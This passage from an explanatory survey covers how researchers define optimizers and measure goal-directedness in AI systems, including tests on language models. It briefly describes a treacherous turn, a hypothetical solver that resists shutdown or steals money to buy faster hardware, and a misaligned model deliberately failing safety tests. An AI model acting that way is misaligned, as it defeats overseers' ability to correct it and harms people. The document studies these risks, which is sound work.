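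Demski points out that people also define selection and control differently. They call something a selection process because of what happens inside it: the process tries options from a set, and something evaluates them. They call something a controller based only on how effective it is at what it does, however it works inside. So the 2019 definition excludes on principle any controller that doesn't search, even one that steers extremely well.

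The difference also affects how to measure optimization power. In a selection process, we can inspect the options and their scores, so we can compare the chosen option with a random one. A guided missile takes only one path, so to measure its power we have to decide which other paths were possible and what an unguided missile would have done. We may also have to infer the guided missile's target. Armstrong's complaints about the choice of baseline are therefore most serious for controllers, which are also the systems that act directly on the world.

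Demski looked for an exact boundary between selection and control and found a counterexample to each proposal. Selection processes often get a perfect evaluation of every option, but the usual method for training neural networks is selection with imperfect feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. In control, earlier choices usually change the value of later ones. A gambler's choices between slot machines with fixed odds don't, but Demski still calls this control because the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull. He came closest with the idea that only the end result matters in selection, while every result along the way matters in control. Natural selection is an exception because it has no final output.

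He ended by considering whether selection and control might be two kinds of analysis, not two kinds of system. We treat a chess program as a selection process when we look at its search tree, and as a controller when we look at its record against human players. He admitted he was probably still somewhat confused about this.

The two analyses can lead to different verdicts on the same system, because a search can do only as well as its model of the world allows. Imagine a fourth agent in the maze that compares routes and picks one that ends at a door, but whose map marks every red object as a door. Its search works perfectly and takes it to the red ball. From outside, it looks the same as the red planner. But if someone corrected the map, this agent would go to the blue door, while the red planner would still go to the ball. We could predict that difference from the mechanistic description,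 but not from observing the agents in both mazes.

Neither kind of system is obviously safe. Demski thinks a system that works like a thermostat or a plant could optimize powerfully for the wrong thing and cause severe problems. He doesn't expect it to plan a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it no longer has to, because such deception seems to require explicit reasoning about the future, which may involve search. But he says nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

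### Solving a problem and changing the world

In *Two senses of “optimizer”*, Skalse distinguishes systems that solve a computational problem from systems that push their environment in some direction. This is close to Demski's distinction between selection and control, and Demski replied that he thought fairly strongly that the two distinctions were the same.

Skalse's computational sense of "optimizer" overlaps with the idea of a selection process, but the two don't quite match. The formula program solves an optimization problem, so it could count as an optimizer in Skalse's sense. It isn't a selection process because it never tries an option, and the 2019 definition excludes it for the same reason. So people who agree to use "optimizer" in a computational sense still have to decide whether it covers any method of solving the problem or only search.

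One person who replied to Skalse showed how easily a system can go from one sense to the other. A SAT solver looks for a way to set true-or-false variables so that every logical condition in a list holds. Ordinarily it has nothing to do with the outside world. But suppose someone wrote down how the world works as a list of such conditions, added a goal, and used an extremely powerful solver to find actions that would achieve it. If the solver's output controlled a robot, the two together would push the world towards the goal. When asked about a solver that finds the plan but doesn't carry it out, the same person leaned towards calling it an optimizer only in the computational sense.

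The solver's code could be the same in both cases, so whether something is an optimizer in the environmental sense can depend on what people connect it to. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge danger by inspecting an algorithm alone. A commenter who prefers mechanistic definitions suggested defining an agent as an optimizer that searches over its own possible actions. This definition excludes a solver that only works on abstract problems, but it would also exclude the red follower, the missile and the plant, which all act without searching.

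Another commenter argued that there is no real distinction between solving a problem and optimizing the environment, because every solver runs on a physical computer and changes that computer's state. Skalse had anticipated this argument by comparing a computer that solves very large linear programs quickly with one that solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The computer that doesn't resist might even be the better solver. Someone else in the discussion said that an optimizer of the environment has to systematically bring about a particular state of it, not just change it.

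The same person then described how a solver might nevertheless start to affect the outside world. Suppose it searches for the program that will produce an answer soonest. One candidate might make the computer's circuits emit radio signals, use them to reach a nearby router, steal money online and order faster hardware. If that produced the answer sooner, the search would favour it. This route is far-fetched, and the search would have to be able to find such a program and predict what it would do. The person who proposed it also suggested blocking it by scoring programs with a fixed formula for how many steps they need, not by the time they actually take. Both versions search over programs, but only in the first can events outside the calculation improve a program's score. The 2019 definition doesn't cover this difference.

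### Goals without an objective function

Barnett doubted that people have an explicit objective function, and Mikulik wanted to talk about goals without assuming that there is one. In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) proposes that a goal could instead be a "goal-model". Many researchers think of an agent as having a world-model, which represents how it believes the world is. A goal-model is the same kind of model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be.

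Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow", because they can score almost any world but usually do so from fairly simple features, such as how much of various goods people consume. He contrasts them with goal-models, which are "local but deep". For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of the ideal cathedral, including how its parts fit together, but might have no meaningful way to score how far another cathedral falls short, or to choose between gambles on two imperfect ones.

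This fits the missile better than it fits simulated annealing. Ngo notes that a rocket fixed on a target keeps checking whether it is on course and corrects its path, without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. He thinks that intelligent agents may steer in a similar way when they are close to their goals, like a chief executive keeping a company on a steady upward path. A high-school student who wants to run a major company is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and first has to select a plan. One commenter disagreed with the student example because the student has only one career. He said that a dancer who learned half a dozen dances and performed them all so that a coach could pick the best would be closer to selection.

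If Ngo is right, a system can represent its goal explicitly without having an objective function. The 2019 definition would exclude such a system, unless closeness to the goal counts as a score. One could relax the definition so that the system only has to represent the state it is steering towards. This would answer part of Barnett's objection, because people are much more likely to have pictures of what they want than a function that scores every outcome. But it would also include the thermostat, because the thermostat's setting is a very small description of the room it is steering towards. Barnett's key collector would probably still not qualify, because a rule for approaching keys doesn't have to represent any desired state of the maze.

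A commenter on Ngo's essay gave decision transformers as a working example. These models learn to predict what happens in recordings of agents, such as agents playing Atari games. To get one to play, someone specifies that the player eventually wins, and the model predicts what such a player would do next and takes that action. It plays reasonably well, even though it has no utility function or reward function and there may be no way to get an estimate from it of its chance of winning.

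It also makes characteristic mistakes. It predicts what a winner would do, so it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win. If winners in the recordings often do something that doesn't help them win, the model may copy it. Someone who described this system as a searcher with the objective of winning would predict its successes but not these errors. The commenter says that fixing one of its weaknesses, the way it predicts its own future choices, would amount to adding a search through possible futures.

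Goal-models would also change what researchers look for inside a network. Ngo suspects that a world-model consists of many smaller models that sometimes conflict and have to be reconciled somehow. A goal-model might work the same way, in which case there would be no single function to extract. Another commenter thought that one could sometimes derive a ranking of outcomes from a goal-model, at least within a limited area, much as one can list a program's outputs in a table. Ngo calls his own idea "fairly inchoate" and says he doesn't really know what a world-model is, so the idea doesn't yet provide a test that researchers could apply to a trained network.

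## Inferring a system's objective from its behaviour

On the behavioural view, a system can be an optimizer without containing an objective function, but there must be some way to infer its objective from what it does. A useful test has to reject most objectives made up after the fact, because some objective will fit even a brick's behaviour perfectly without helping to predict it.

### The intentional stance

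The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a system has a goal if treating it as having one is a good way to predict its behaviour. He called this taking the intentional stance, which involves asking what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do. Someone could instead take the physical stance and predict the behaviour from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses when a system is better described by its goal and when by its mechanism. Physics describes a thrown stone better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the mechanical description "if it's too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, plays well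 even without the program's tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. So this test can find a goal in a system that does no search, even though the 2019 definition of an optimizer would exclude such a system.

The UCB algorithm, which Daniel Filan fully understands and still regards as an optimizer, is a problem for this test. Anyone with the source code can compute what UCB will choose, so attributing a goal to it doesn't improve their predictions. If a system had a goal only when attributing one helped someone predict it, UCB would have a goal for some people and not for others.

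Dennett had already answered this kind of objection in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. He argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every element, whether or not anyone uses that description. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. Anyone who knows the rule can compute every cell. But a certain group of five cells, called a glider, travels diagonally across the grid, and someone who notices this can predict where it will be with very little computation. The glider is still there if someone computes every cell instead, and likewise UCB can still have a goal when someone has its code.

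This makes goals independent of what a particular observer knows. But someone still has to decide how to measure a description's efficiency and how many wrong predictions to tolerate. The formal measures that follow differ in these choices.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned the two stances into competing hypotheses. They call a system a device if the description maps its inputs directly to its outputs, and an agent if the description specifies a goal and derives the outputs from it. Their method starts with a record of what the system observed and did:

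1. Calculate how probable the recorded actions are under each possible device, and take a weighted average.
2. Do the same for agents. For each possible goal, work out the best action at every step, and allow for some mistakes.
3. Give the two hypotheses equal odds to begin with, and update with Bayes' rule.

The result is

P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)]

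Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. A device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, or about 280 trillion different devices. An agent has one of only four goals, each to reach a different balloon. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

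| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 were enough | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

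The slow trip to the blue balloon shows that a system can be quite inefficient and still look like an agent. A change of goal is harder to account for. When the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one, treating it as a device explained its path better than treating it as an agent with a single goal. Treating it as an agent that could occasionally switch goals explained the path far better than either.

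The random case is less convincing because the method forces a choice between two hypotheses that both explain random moves poorly. The result for the wall-turning triangle also depends on the list of goals. Someone might say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, but the method couldn't test this because it wasn't one of the four goals.

A more general version considers every computable device and gives shorter programs more weight. This creates another problem, because a device program can contain a goal and a planner that pursues it, so the best device description is never longer than the agent description by more than a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing devices for computing time. But agents' planning is not penalized, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose a heavier penalty for complicated goals to compensate. They call their definition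 of agency relative, and these adjustments show how much it depends on the penalties the observer chooses.

### Whether the system would adapt

An observer who has only a record of what a system did can also mistake an accident for a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

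Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three icy squares. It goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose researchers put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. Left is now the better choice. If the mouse switches to it, then its choice depends on where the cheese is.

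Other experiments can reveal whether the mouse wants the cheese or just likes being on a particular square. Suppose the mouse also adapts when the researchers make the ice so slippery that it usually goes the wrong way. They then change the setup so that its position no longer affects whether it gets any cheese. A mouse that only wanted the cheese would have no reason to keep adapting to the ice and would stop, while one that liked the right-hand square for its own sake would continue.

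This test classifies some systems in surprising ways. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the swap, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process that trains a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the resulting policy, because it stays fixed after training.

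That is a problem for anyone who wants to know about the system people deploy. The test probably doesn't exclude every trained model, though. A language model with fixed weights can read in its prompt that two buttons have changed places, and press the other one. Whether the model passes may depend on how the researchers tell it about the change.

To run the test, experimenters also have to change the effects of the system's actions, make sure that the system can learn about the change, and observe its behaviour many times. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies the right decisions and goals, but the proof assumes that every agent acts optimally after every change. A real system that fails to adapt may have no goal, but it may also have missed the change or been unable to work out a better policy.

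### How much a goal improves on guessing

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is the amount by which the best-fitting goal predicts a system's choices better than uniform guessing. For a known utility function, they calculate it as follows:

1. For each level of success that the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This allows for systems that pursue a goal badly, and assumes as little else as possible.
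2. For a single decision, each of these policies chooses an action with probability proportional to e^(βU). U is the action's expected utility, and β controls how reliably the policy picks better actions.
3. Find the β that best predicts what the system really does.
4. Take the average log-probability of the system's choices under that policy, and subtract the average log-probability under uniform guessing.

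For example, a mouse might move towards the cheese 80% of the time, where getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. When β is ln 2, the two actions have weights of 2 and 1/2, so the model moves towards the cheese with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln(1/2), or about −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

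A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely the behaviour is to be an accident. They note that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

When the utility function is unknown, the method is to search a whole class of utility functions and keep the highest score. This brings back the problem of the brick, because any deterministic system scores perfectly on the goal of doing exactly what it does. To avoid this, someone has to choose target variables that exclude the system's own actions. Scoring a language model on the text it writes, for example, wouldn't reveal much. Choosing the wrong variables can also make a strongly goal-directed system look aimless.

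In one of their experiments, the search went wrong in a less obvious way, by favouring a goal other than the reward for which the policy was optimal. On a grid with a cliff, they varied the number of goal squares from one to four and took policies that were optimal for reaching any of them. As they added goal squares, the score for the real reward fell, because the task became easier and more policies would succeed at it. But the search over utility functions still found a high score, because the optimal policy went to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal of reaching only those squares fitted it better.

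The score also can't always distinguish a system's ultimate goal from its intermediate goals. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect its target only through some intermediate variable, its score for that variable is at least as high as its score for the target. This helps when looking for evidence of long-term goals, because they will show up in how the system acts on near-term outcomes. Finding out which of the two is the ultimate goal would require an experiment like the one that makes cheese independent of position.

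| Measure | What an observer needs | What can mislead the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | A record of inputs and outputs, a model of the environment, and lists of possible goals and devices | A goal that isn't on the list, or behaviour that suits a goal by accident |
| Kenton and colleagues | Repeated experiments that change what the system's actions do, and a way for the system to learn of the changes | A system that doesn't notice a change or can't work out how to respond |
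| MacDermott and colleagues | The system's policy or many examples of its choices, a set of target variables, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment | The wrong target variables, or a change in the situations that the system meets |

None of these methods requires looking inside the system. MacDermott and colleagues nevertheless think that reverse-engineering a network might show which variables its goals concern, and that the answer might be more reliable in new situations. They chose a behavioural measure because it seemed more tractable at the time.

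### One action and opposite goals

Each measure needs some assumption about how a system's goals lead to its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, investigate what someone can infer without such an assumption. They divide behaviour into a reward function, which specifies the system's goals, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and includes all of the system's reasoning ability and biases.

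In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has to call or fold, after which the hand ends. She calls. Suppose calling is the better choice for someone who wants money, represented as a reward of 1 for calling and 0 for folding. At least three descriptions fit what she did.

| Description of Alice | Reward for calling | Reward for folding | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
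| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Rule-follower with no reward | 0 | 0 | Calls regardless of the rewards |

Watching Alice play more hands doesn't help us work out what she wants. If we reverse both the reward and the way she responds to rewards, her behaviour stays the same in every situation. The rule-follower's rule can likewise cover every hand she will ever play. For *any* reward function, some planner turns it into Alice's behaviour, so even complete knowledge of her policy doesn't limit what she might want.

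Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out an anti-rational Alice when simplicity means the length of the shortest program. Suppose the shortest program for Alice's whole policy is 1,000 bits long. Any planner and reward function that fit her behaviour also generate this policy, so a program for the two can't be much shorter than 1,000 bits. Describing Alice as a rule-follower takes only the policy and a short instruction to ignore rewards, so that description is close to the minimum length. The anti-rational description is about as long as the rational one because it adds little more than two minus signs.

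They also argue that a sensible account of a real person would be longer than these trivial ones, because it has to specify which of the person's habits are preferences and which are mistakes. For example, people who have just thought about the last digits of their social security number will pay different amounts for the same goods depending on those digits, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account would have to include the exact size of such effects. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The formal results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer is very short.

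Alice's goal can be unclear even if she is rational. Her full house loses only if Bob has four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and expect him to win because he seems so confident. In either case she is acting rationally, given her beliefs.

Armstrong and Mindermann write out two algorithms for her. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* half. Anyone who could see which one she was using would know what she wanted, provided that the variables meant what their names suggest. Such names can be misleading, as in Filan's maze program, where the "my_utility" variable specified the opposite of what the program did.

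How much the result weakens the behavioural view depends on why someone wants to know the objective. All three descriptions in the table predict the same calls and folds, so someone who only wants to predict what Alice will do under her present policy needn't choose between them. The choice matters if her planner changes. If an anti-rational Alice who wants to lose learned to plan well, she would start folding her winning hands. The choice also matters to people who want to predict what an AI system will do once they make it more capable.

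It also matters for a machine that tries to help Alice get what she wants. If the machine assumes nothing about her planner, anything it does could be at least half as bad, by her real standards, as the worst possible mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what counts as a likely goal or as roughly rational behaviour. This seems right, but the assumptions can be fairly weak. If a program beats strong players at chess thousands of times, we can reasonably assume that it isn't trying, and failing, to lose. Arghal and colleagues cite a theorem by Amin and Singh that someone who can design the test environments can, in principle, identify the goal of an agent that always acts optimally. Goals are hardest to infer for systems that have uneven abilities and make systematic mistakes, as people and many language models do.

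### Whether there is a fact to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that better assumptions would solve the problem. Besides arguing that many different mechanisms can realize the same goal, they raise several problems for measures based on behaviour. In one example, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Nothing the mouse does affects whether it gets cheese, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering. A similar problem arises if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

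MacDermott and colleagues' proposed score is 0 in the grid with no cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score there, so it doesn't establish that the mouse has no goal. That's correct, but MacDermott and colleagues had already said that a low score may only reflect a lack of evidence. The sensible response is to test the mouse in a grid that contains cheese.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese or an end to its hunger. Researchers can test each alternative, for example by swapping the cheese for another food with the same protein. But every goal has more specific versions, so no finite set of tests can rule out all but one.

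A mouse's goal is also harder to infer when other mice are present. Suppose two mice smell the same cheese, and each can see what the other does. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the other mouse's best move depends on which. Each mouse's choice then depends on the other's, which violates the model's assumption that cause and effect never form a loop. Game theory has methods for such cases, but the calculations grow exponentially with the number of decisions. This is a serious practical limit on studying AI systems that interact with people and each other, but it doesn't imply that the mice have no goals.

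Looking inside a system doesn't avoid all of these problems, because a goal may depend partly on the outside world. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that learns to search for cheese but represents only "something yellow". They also cite research on mice whose brain cells track progress through a task without needing to represent the goal itself. A researcher looking for a representation of cheese in either kind of mouse might not find one, even if the mouse reliably got the cheese.

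Some researchers think that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, so they would prefer to run realistic simulations with many agents and see what behaviour emerges. That is a good way to discover harmful behaviour, but someone still has to predict how far the results will apply outside the simulation, and attributing a goal to the agents is often the shortest way to express that prediction.

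Their rejection of objective measurement sounds more sceptical than their arguments justify. The mouse's score of 0.19 depends on the choice of utility function and variables, but once those are fixed, anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same number. Under the same choices, a mouse that ignored the cheese would score 0. Several descriptions of a goal can be correct at once, as Dennett would agree, but some descriptions are still better than others.

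### Tests on language models

A language model that fails at a task may be unable to do it, or it may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses its capabilities to achieve the goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its capabilities − random result)

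Suppose stacking two random blocks makes a tower 15 cm high on average, and a model would average 17 cm if it measured the blocks as well as it could. If its towers average 16.5 cm, it achieves 1.5 cm of the possible 2 cm improvement and scores 0.75. A clumsy model can therefore score 1 if it does as well as its limited abilities allow.

To estimate those abilities, the researchers gave each part of a task to the model separately. In one task, the model was given three to five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. The researchers separately asked the model only to estimate one block's height and recorded its errors. They then used those errors to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well during the full task.

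Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task and subtask for each number of blocks. Most of the models didn't use their full abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short on the tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them.

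High ability didn't guarantee a high score. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement of blocks when that was all they had to do. They did no better than the other models in a larger task, where they also had to choose the arrangement and cope with random disturbances and irrelevant text. The models came in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also kept much the same order in a separate test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about a model.

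Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it did far worse than its measuring ability allowed.

These numbers are for models from early 2025, and the study left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified is a bigger limitation, because a model that stops measuring early may be trying half-heartedly to build the tower, or it may be fully pursuing a different objective, such as a good tower with a short answer. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to be brief and finish on time. The score is low under either explanation, because it measures only how far the model pursues the goal in its instructions.

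Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B in more detail, giving it ten attempts at each of 300 grids that varied in size and number of walls. The model made a larger share of suboptimal moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls, so part of what looked like weak goal-directedness was probably a lack of ability. The researchers then reflected or rotated the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, which is good evidence that the model was responding to the task and not to a quirk of the layout.

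The model again favoured a useless key in a grid with two equally short routes to the goal, one of which had a key on it. It picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs when the key was on the grid and in 75.5% when it wasn't, but with about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance.

"It wants to reach the goal" predicts most of this model's moves, and "it is also drawn to keys" predicts some of the rest. By Dennett's test, the second description is justified if it continues to improve predictions on new grids. The experiment doesn't show whether the model values keys, wrongly believes that it may need one, or moves towards them out of habit.

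Researchers found the attraction to keys only because they suspected it and built grids to reveal it. Arghal and colleagues also warn that a system with the wrong goals might behave well, or deliberately fail a safety test, when that serves those goals. They therefore test the model's behaviour and also examine its internal representations.

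## Whether success requires a particular internal structure

If only one kind of mechanism could make a system highly effective, then finding that a system was highly effective would be enough to tell us how it worked. The behavioural and mechanistic definitions would apply to the same systems, at least among the effective ones, so the choice between them would matter little.

### A machine that looks up its replies

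In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On his view, two systems could do exactly the same things, and would have done the same things in any other circumstances, even though only one of them is intelligent.

Block's example is a machine for typed conversation. Its builders have worked out a sensible reply to everything a person could type in any conversation up to a certain length. The machine finds the conversation so far in a table and prints the stored reply. It works like the program that prints a stored answer, but is vastly larger. Block concludes that the machine isn't intelligent, even if an intelligent person would have given the same replies. He argues that some internal structures can't produce intelligence, but not that only one can.

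A later critic agreed that the machine isn't intelligent but argued that the fault lies in its answers, comparing it to a man who courts someone by reciting poetry that a friend whispers to him. The critic may be right about intelligence, but the argument doesn't help anyone who can see only the answers.

The table would be enormous. Suppose the machine receives one byte per step, about one typed character, for 20 steps. That is just enough for "Where were you born?" Each byte has 256 possible values, so the number of possible histories is

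256²⁰ = 2¹⁶⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁴⁸

The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so a table with one atom per entry would use about 1% of them. For 40 characters, the table would need about 2 × 10⁹⁶ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

This doesn't settle what "intelligent" or "optimizer" means, because a definition also has to classify things that nobody can build. People also disagree about whether small tables are optimizers, including the 96-byte table of 256 answers that matches the exhaustive program.

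If a computer of ordinary size holds a sensible conversation for an hour, we can infer that it isn't Block's machine and must produce its replies in some more compact way. Only a tiny fraction of possible policies have a program short enough to fit on any real disk, and those policies must have some regularity that the program uses. But the computer's size doesn't show whether the program searches, applies a formula or follows a long list of rules.

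### The agent structure problem

In 2019 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. The reference page *Agent structure problem* describes a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. *Defining agents* describes this structure as including a world model and values, and expresses the hope that people could detect an agent by finding where a system represents them.

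Garrabrant didn't think a giant table was a direct counterexample, because perhaps only something with an agent's architecture could fill it in. A short program that prints every possible table isn't a counterexample either, since somebody would still have to pick out the right table. His longer version of the conjecture therefore allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history or in whatever process brought the program to our attention.

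This makes the conjecture easier to believe but less useful. Someone who found Block's machine could infer that it had clever builders, just as they could infer that a bottle cap had a designer, but they would learn nothing about how the machine itself works. Natural selection is also awkward for the longer version, because it produced agents but doesn't obviously have an agent's architecture. One participant in the discussion suggested looking only for some "interesting physical structure" in the system's past, such as an optimization architecture. Another replied that he wouldn't know how to begin to work out whether optimization behaviour implies an optimization architecture.

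Alex Altair tries to make the question more precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) by taking a class of policies, keeping only those that perform well, and asking whether they have the structure of an agent. John Wentworth calls results of this kind selection theorems.

Altair's version sets a fixed limit on the length of the program, which rules out the tables. A one-megabyte program has room for a one-byte reply to each of the 65,536 possible two-byte inputs, but not to each of the 16.8 million three-byte inputs. Each additional byte of input multiplies the size of the table by 256.

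The one-line rule that moves towards 3 is effective and nothing like an agent, but it is too short for a limit on length to exclude. To exclude it, the filter also has to test systems in many different environments or with many different goals. Someone must also specify how to measure agent structure, and a commenter pointed out that the measure should register a policy that merely contains a smaller agent. Altair acknowledges that there isn't yet a theorem, or even a mathematical conjecture. He hopes that some intuitive criterion of robust optimization will imply a very particular structure, which would be a reason to define agent structure that way. That reason would be convincing only if people had chosen the criterion before they knew what it implied.

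### What a good regulator has to model

Some theorems concern one part of this structure, the world model. The oldest is Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), whose slogan is that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.

In their setting, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together produce an outcome. A good regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which means making it as predictable as possible. For example, a regulator that turns on the heating exactly when a room is cold might keep the room always comfortable, in which case the outcome would have zero entropy. If the regulator tossed a coin on cold days to decide whether to turn on the heating, the room would be comfortable only some of the time, and the entropy would be higher.

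Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem proves much less than its slogan. Under several strong assumptions, it proves that the regulator must have a deterministic policy, a fixed rule that assigns an action to each state. Conant and Ashby then interpret this rule as a model of the system. But the rule may assign the same action to every state. Suppose a regulator has to keep the flow through a pipe constant while the water pressure varies. It can keep the valve shut, so that the flow is always zero. By Conant and Ashby's standard, this rule is a model of the water supply, though the regulator never needs to read the pressure.

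Entropy also doesn't measure whether an outcome is good. A regulator that keeps a room freezing all year scores as well as one that keeps it comfortable.

### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to what it senses, without building an internal representation. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that achieves enough different goals must have a world model, which they define as an estimate, with limited error, of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

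The paper's environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach every state from every other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible policy. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

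To see how to extract the model, suppose a robot pushes a stiff door, which opens with probability 0.7. An observer who doesn't know this number gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- press a green button first, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times
- press a red button first, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times

The robot has to commit itself with its first action, and a perfectly competent robot chooses whichever option is more likely to succeed.

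| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | First button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

The observer repeats the question for each k and finds that the robot switches from red to green at k = 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10, or 0.7. The observer never has to watch the robot push the door. Repeating this procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole world model.

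Ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because the robot would also switch at 7 if the door opened with probability 0.73. A less competent robot makes the estimate rougher. If δ is 0.5, the robot may choose the worse option whenever that option's chance of success is at least half that of the better one. It can then choose either button when k is 6 or 7, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8, and the observer's estimate would be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8.

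### Competence, goal length and error

Richens and colleagues prove a general limit on the error. If p is the true probability of a transition, then

error ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Ten attempts at the door give a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the button and two for each attempt. With p = 0.7, the limit is about 0.14 for a perfect agent and 0.20 when δ is 0.5. At a depth of 2,001, it falls to about 0.02 even for the less competent agent. An agent that succeeds a tenth as often as a perfect agent reveals an equally accurate model at a depth of 10,001. Longer goals can therefore make up for low competence, unless the agent fails completely.

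The proof uses far fewer goals than the assumption covers. Competence on every goal up to such a depth looks very unrealistic, but for each transition the proof needs only a series of either-or questions like those about the door. These goals also have no deadline, so a robot that wanders off can return and try again.

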